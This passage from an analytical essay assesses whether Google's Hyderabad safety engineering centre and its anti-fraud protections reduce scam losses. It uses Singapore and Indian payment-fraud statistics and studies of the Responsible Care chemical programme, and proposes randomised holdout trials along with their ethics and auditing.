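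Displacement could be costly because victims lose much more to impersonation scams than to malware scams. The average impersonation victim lost about S$100,000 in 2024, while the average malware victim lost about S$18,000 in 2023. Impersonation losses rose by S$58.8 million in 2024, while malware losses, excluding the laptop theft, fell by about S$30 million. If displaced malware gangs had caused the whole rise in impersonation, victims as a whole would have been worse off.

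That is very unlikely. Impersonation cases rose most sharply in the first half of 2025, when they almost tripled from a year earlier. Malware scams were rising at the same time, which would be surprising if the same criminals were moving from one to the other. Some may have done so, but the police figures don't identify the gangs.

There is better evidence that scammers have changed tactics within app-based fraud. The police reported in 2025 that scammers had begun sending victims to fake investment apps in official app stores, where Google's block doesn't apply. These apps show invented profits so that victims keep paying in. It is unclear whether the scammers chose official stores to avoid the block.

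Displacement can also make a protection look more effective than it is. If malware gangs switch to a scam in the comparison group, fraud in that group rises because of the protection. Reporting the effect on all fraud, as well as on the type the protection targets, addresses this.

### India's payment fraud

The Indian case bears more directly on what a centre achieves, because Google ties its charter for India to the Hyderabad centre. The charter cites fraud on UPI, the national system for instant payments between bank accounts, as a reason for the work.

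According to government figures, UPI fraud came to ₹1,087 crore in the financial year 2023-24 and ₹981 crore in 2024-25. (A crore is 10 million, and the financial year begins in April.) In the first eight months of 2025-26, through November 2025, it came to ₹805 crore, a monthly rate 23% higher than in 2024-25.

Indians were also making far more payments. The table adjusts for this with rounded totals from the National Payments Corporation of India, which runs UPI.

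| Period | Fraud | Fraud per month | Value of UPI payments | Fraud per ₹100,000 paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 to March 2024 | ₹1,087 crore | ₹91 crore | ₹200 trillion | ₹5.4 |
| April 2024 to March 2025 | ₹981 crore | ₹82 crore | ₹261 trillion | ₹3.8 |
| April to November 2025 | ₹805 crore | ₹101 crore | ₹202 trillion | ₹4.0 |

As a share of the money passing through the system, fraud fell by about 31% and then rose by about 6%. This adjusted figure is a better guide to how risky a payment is, but the unadjusted figure better reflects how much people lost.

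Nearly all the improvement came before the Hyderabad centre opened in June 2025, so it isn't evidence that the centre succeeded. Nor does the timing show that the centre failed, because a few months is too short for a new centre to affect national fraud, and the rate might have risen further without it.

The charter makes this mistake easier. Adkins and Lobana give ₹1,087 crore as the figure for 2024, but it covers the year that ended in March 2024. A reader who took it as the level just before the centre opened, and compared it with a later annual total, would credit the centre with a fall that had already happened. The newer, lower total covers a year that ended more than two months before Google published the charter.

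UPI fraud is also a small part of the problem. Two published counts put India's losses to all cyber fraud in 2025 at ₹19,813 crore and ₹22,495 crore, a difference of about 14%. The home ministry's total for 2024 was about ₹22,845 crore, so losses fell by 13% on one count and by less than 2% on the other. Late complaints and corrections may explain the gap between the counts, but it is bigger than any effect a single office could plausibly have had on the national total in six months.

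Singapore's figures have also been revised upward. In August 2025 the police put losses for the first half of that year at S$456.4 million. A year later, the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) gave S$500.2 million for the same six months, and reported that losses had since fallen by 17.9%, to S$410.6 million. The fall is only 10% if the new figure is compared with the first estimate for 2025. Revisions have tended to raise these totals, so comparing a new total with a revised one will often look like progress.

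### What happened with an older safety charter

Researchers have had much longer to study Responsible Care, a voluntary chemical industry programme. It began in Canada in the 1980s, and the main American trade association adopted it in 1988, a few years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Member companies agreed to follow codes of practice on pollution, accidents and other risks. In its early years, the American programme had no outside certification and no explicit penalties for members that didn't follow the codes.

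The comparison is useful because outsiders had good data on outcomes. American law required plants to report their toxic chemical releases to a public register, whether or not their owners belonged to the programme.

In a study published in 2000, Andrew King and Michael Lenox used this register to compare members with non-members between 1987 and 1996, adjusting for each plant's size and branch of the industry. Companies that polluted more than similar ones were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members.

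If dirtier companies join, a simple comparison of members and non-members will make the programme look bad even if it works. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in a 2013 study of 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies, covering 1988 to 2001. They used statistical methods meant to separate the effect of membership from the reasons companies joined. They found that plants whose owners belonged to the programme raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants.

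Pollution across all the plants in that study was falling by about 4% a year. Many members of Responsible Care could therefore have accurately reported falling emissions and credited the programme, even though the evidence suggests their emissions would have fallen faster without it. Google's running totals have the same weakness because none has a comparison group.

The same two researchers reached a very different result for accidents. In a separate 2013 paper, they estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of roughly 69%. Both results could be right, because managers have a strong reason to prevent an explosion, which damages the company's own plant and attracts press coverage. Most routine pollution does the company much less harm. If this explains the difference, companies worked hardest on the part of the charter that also served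 their own interests.

Neither result transfers directly to Google. Researchers could compare the many companies in Responsible Care with outsiders, but the India charter covers only Google, which has no equivalent without a charter. The chemical studies still give two reasons for caution. A charter can succeed at one of its aims and fail at another, so a single verdict on the whole document would be misleading. Researchers could find this out only because the companies did not control the data.

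### A better test

Google could learn far more about its protections from an experiment than anyone can learn from national statistics. In the simplest kind, the company gives a new protection to most users and withholds it for a while from a small, randomly chosen holdout group. Because the selection is random, the two groups should be alike in everything else, including which bank rules and laws apply to them. That removes most of the problems with the Singapore estimate. Thomas and colleagues' password study had no such holdout group.

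Fraud is rare for any one person, so the groups have to be large. Suppose that one user in 2,000 loses money to malware each year and that a protection halves this. A standard formula gives the number needed in each group:

> n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the risk without the protection (0.0005) and p₂ is the risk with it (0.00025). The 7.84 comes from accepting a 5% chance of finding an effect that doesn't exist and a 20% chance of missing a real one. The study would need about 94,000 phones in each group for a year, a small number for Google.

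Finding out who lost money is harder, because Google has records of blocked installations while the bank and the police have records of thefts. Matching these records for each person would create a sensitive database. Alternatively, Google could randomly assign districts instead of phones, launching a feature first in half of India's more than 700 districts. The authorities could then compare complaints from the two halves without learning anything about an individual phone. This design needs more people, since neighbours share local conditions, but it can also detect displacement to other kinds of fraud if the authorities count every kind.

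A staggered launch is a similar method. Companies often release features in stages, so places still waiting for a feature can be compared with those that already have it. Google's fraud block reached India about eight months after Singapore, but the order was not random. Companies and governments tend to start where a problem is worst, and such problems often ease without intervention, so a decline after launch may not be due to the feature.

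Singapore's rules for online platforms provide an accidental example. In June 2024 the government required Meta, Telegram, WeChat and Carousell to take measures against scams. Scam cases involving the designated services fell by 36.5% in 2025, while cases on TikTok, which had no such duty until September 2025, rose by 37.8%. After TikTok joined the list, its cases fell by 16.2% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier. Two falls at different times, each after the rules took effect, are more persuasive than one. The comparison could still mislead, since the government may have added TikTok because its cases were unusually high, and some scammers may have moved there from Facebook.

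In a good test, Google would also publish a plan before the launch, stating what it would measure, for how long, and how large an effect would count as success. The Singapore data show which details matter. The plan should say whether cases or losses are the main measure, so that nobody can choose the more flattering one afterwards. It could cap each loss at, say, S$100,000 to keep one very large cryptocurrency theft from dominating the total. It should also set a date for the final count, perhaps six months after the test ends, and treat late reports from every group the same way.

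Outsiders would then need access to the data. An independent team could keep the list of which phones or districts received the protection, collect fraud reports from banks and the police, and publish the result whatever it was. If Google did the analysis alone, it could publish only the successful trials.

Google may already run such experiments internally, since large software companies routinely test new designs on random groups of users. But Google does not appear to have published one that measures money lost to fraud.

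### Whether withholding protection is ethical

Some people in the holdout group will lose their savings, which is the obvious objection to the test. Based on the numbers above, about 47 of 94,000 users without the protection would lose money in a year, compared with 23 or 24 if they had it. About 23 people would therefore suffer a serious loss because of the test. In Singapore, the average malware victim lost about S$18,000 in 2023.

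Withholding a protection that Google already knows to be effective, such as the detection of a known banking virus, would do too much harm to the holdout group. A test is easier to justify when the company doesn't know whether a feature works, or whether it does more good than harm. The fraud block stops people from installing legitimate apps, and users can learn to ignore warnings if they see them often. People in the holdout group avoid these harms, so before the test it isn't certain which group is better off. Doctors accept randomised trials of new medicines for the same reason.

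Delay is also more common than the objection implies. For about eight months, people in Singapore had a protection that no one in India had. If Google had chosen by lottery which Indian states received it first, no more people would have had to wait, and the company would have learned something from the delay.

Several precautions would reduce the harm further. The holdout group could keep the existing warnings and lose only the new block. An independent monitor could stop the test as soon as the benefit was clear. Google could compare two versions of a protection, so that nobody went without. It could also promise to reimburse anyone in the holdout group who lost money to the fraud being tested. At Singapore's average loss, covering all 47 victims would cost about S$850,000. The company would have to keep the promise secret until the test ended, because otherwise some users might become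 careless and some criminals might file false claims.

Consent is more difficult. Few people read the terms that allow a company to experiment on them, and a user who later learned that they had been randomly assigned to go without a protection would have good reason to be angry. An ethics committee from outside the company should approve any test in which people could lose money. However, a company that gives everyone an untested protection is also experimenting on them, but without a comparison group.

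### Testing the centre itself

A trial of this kind would show whether a protection works, but not whether the centre was necessary. Testing that would require randomly assigning a large number of safety engineering centres to cities, which nobody can do. With only four centres, even perfect outcome data could not rule out coincidence.

Google could still keep better evidence of what a centre adds. Before opening one, it could list the projects its existing teams had already planned, with their expected completion dates, and leave a copy with an outside auditor. A few years later, the auditor could look for protections that were not on the list or that arrived much earlier than planned. The auditor would also need to ask what work the engineers had stopped doing. If a team in Hyderabad built a scam filter because its members had left similar work in another office, the centre might have added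 almost nothing.

Managers could make their original list too pessimistic, on purpose or not, because low expectations would make the centre look better. An auditor could check the list against budgets and project records from the time, and against how long similar projects took at offices not called safety centres, such as Google's engineering site in Singapore. The four existing centres can no longer write such a list in advance, but old planning documents would be a reasonable substitute.
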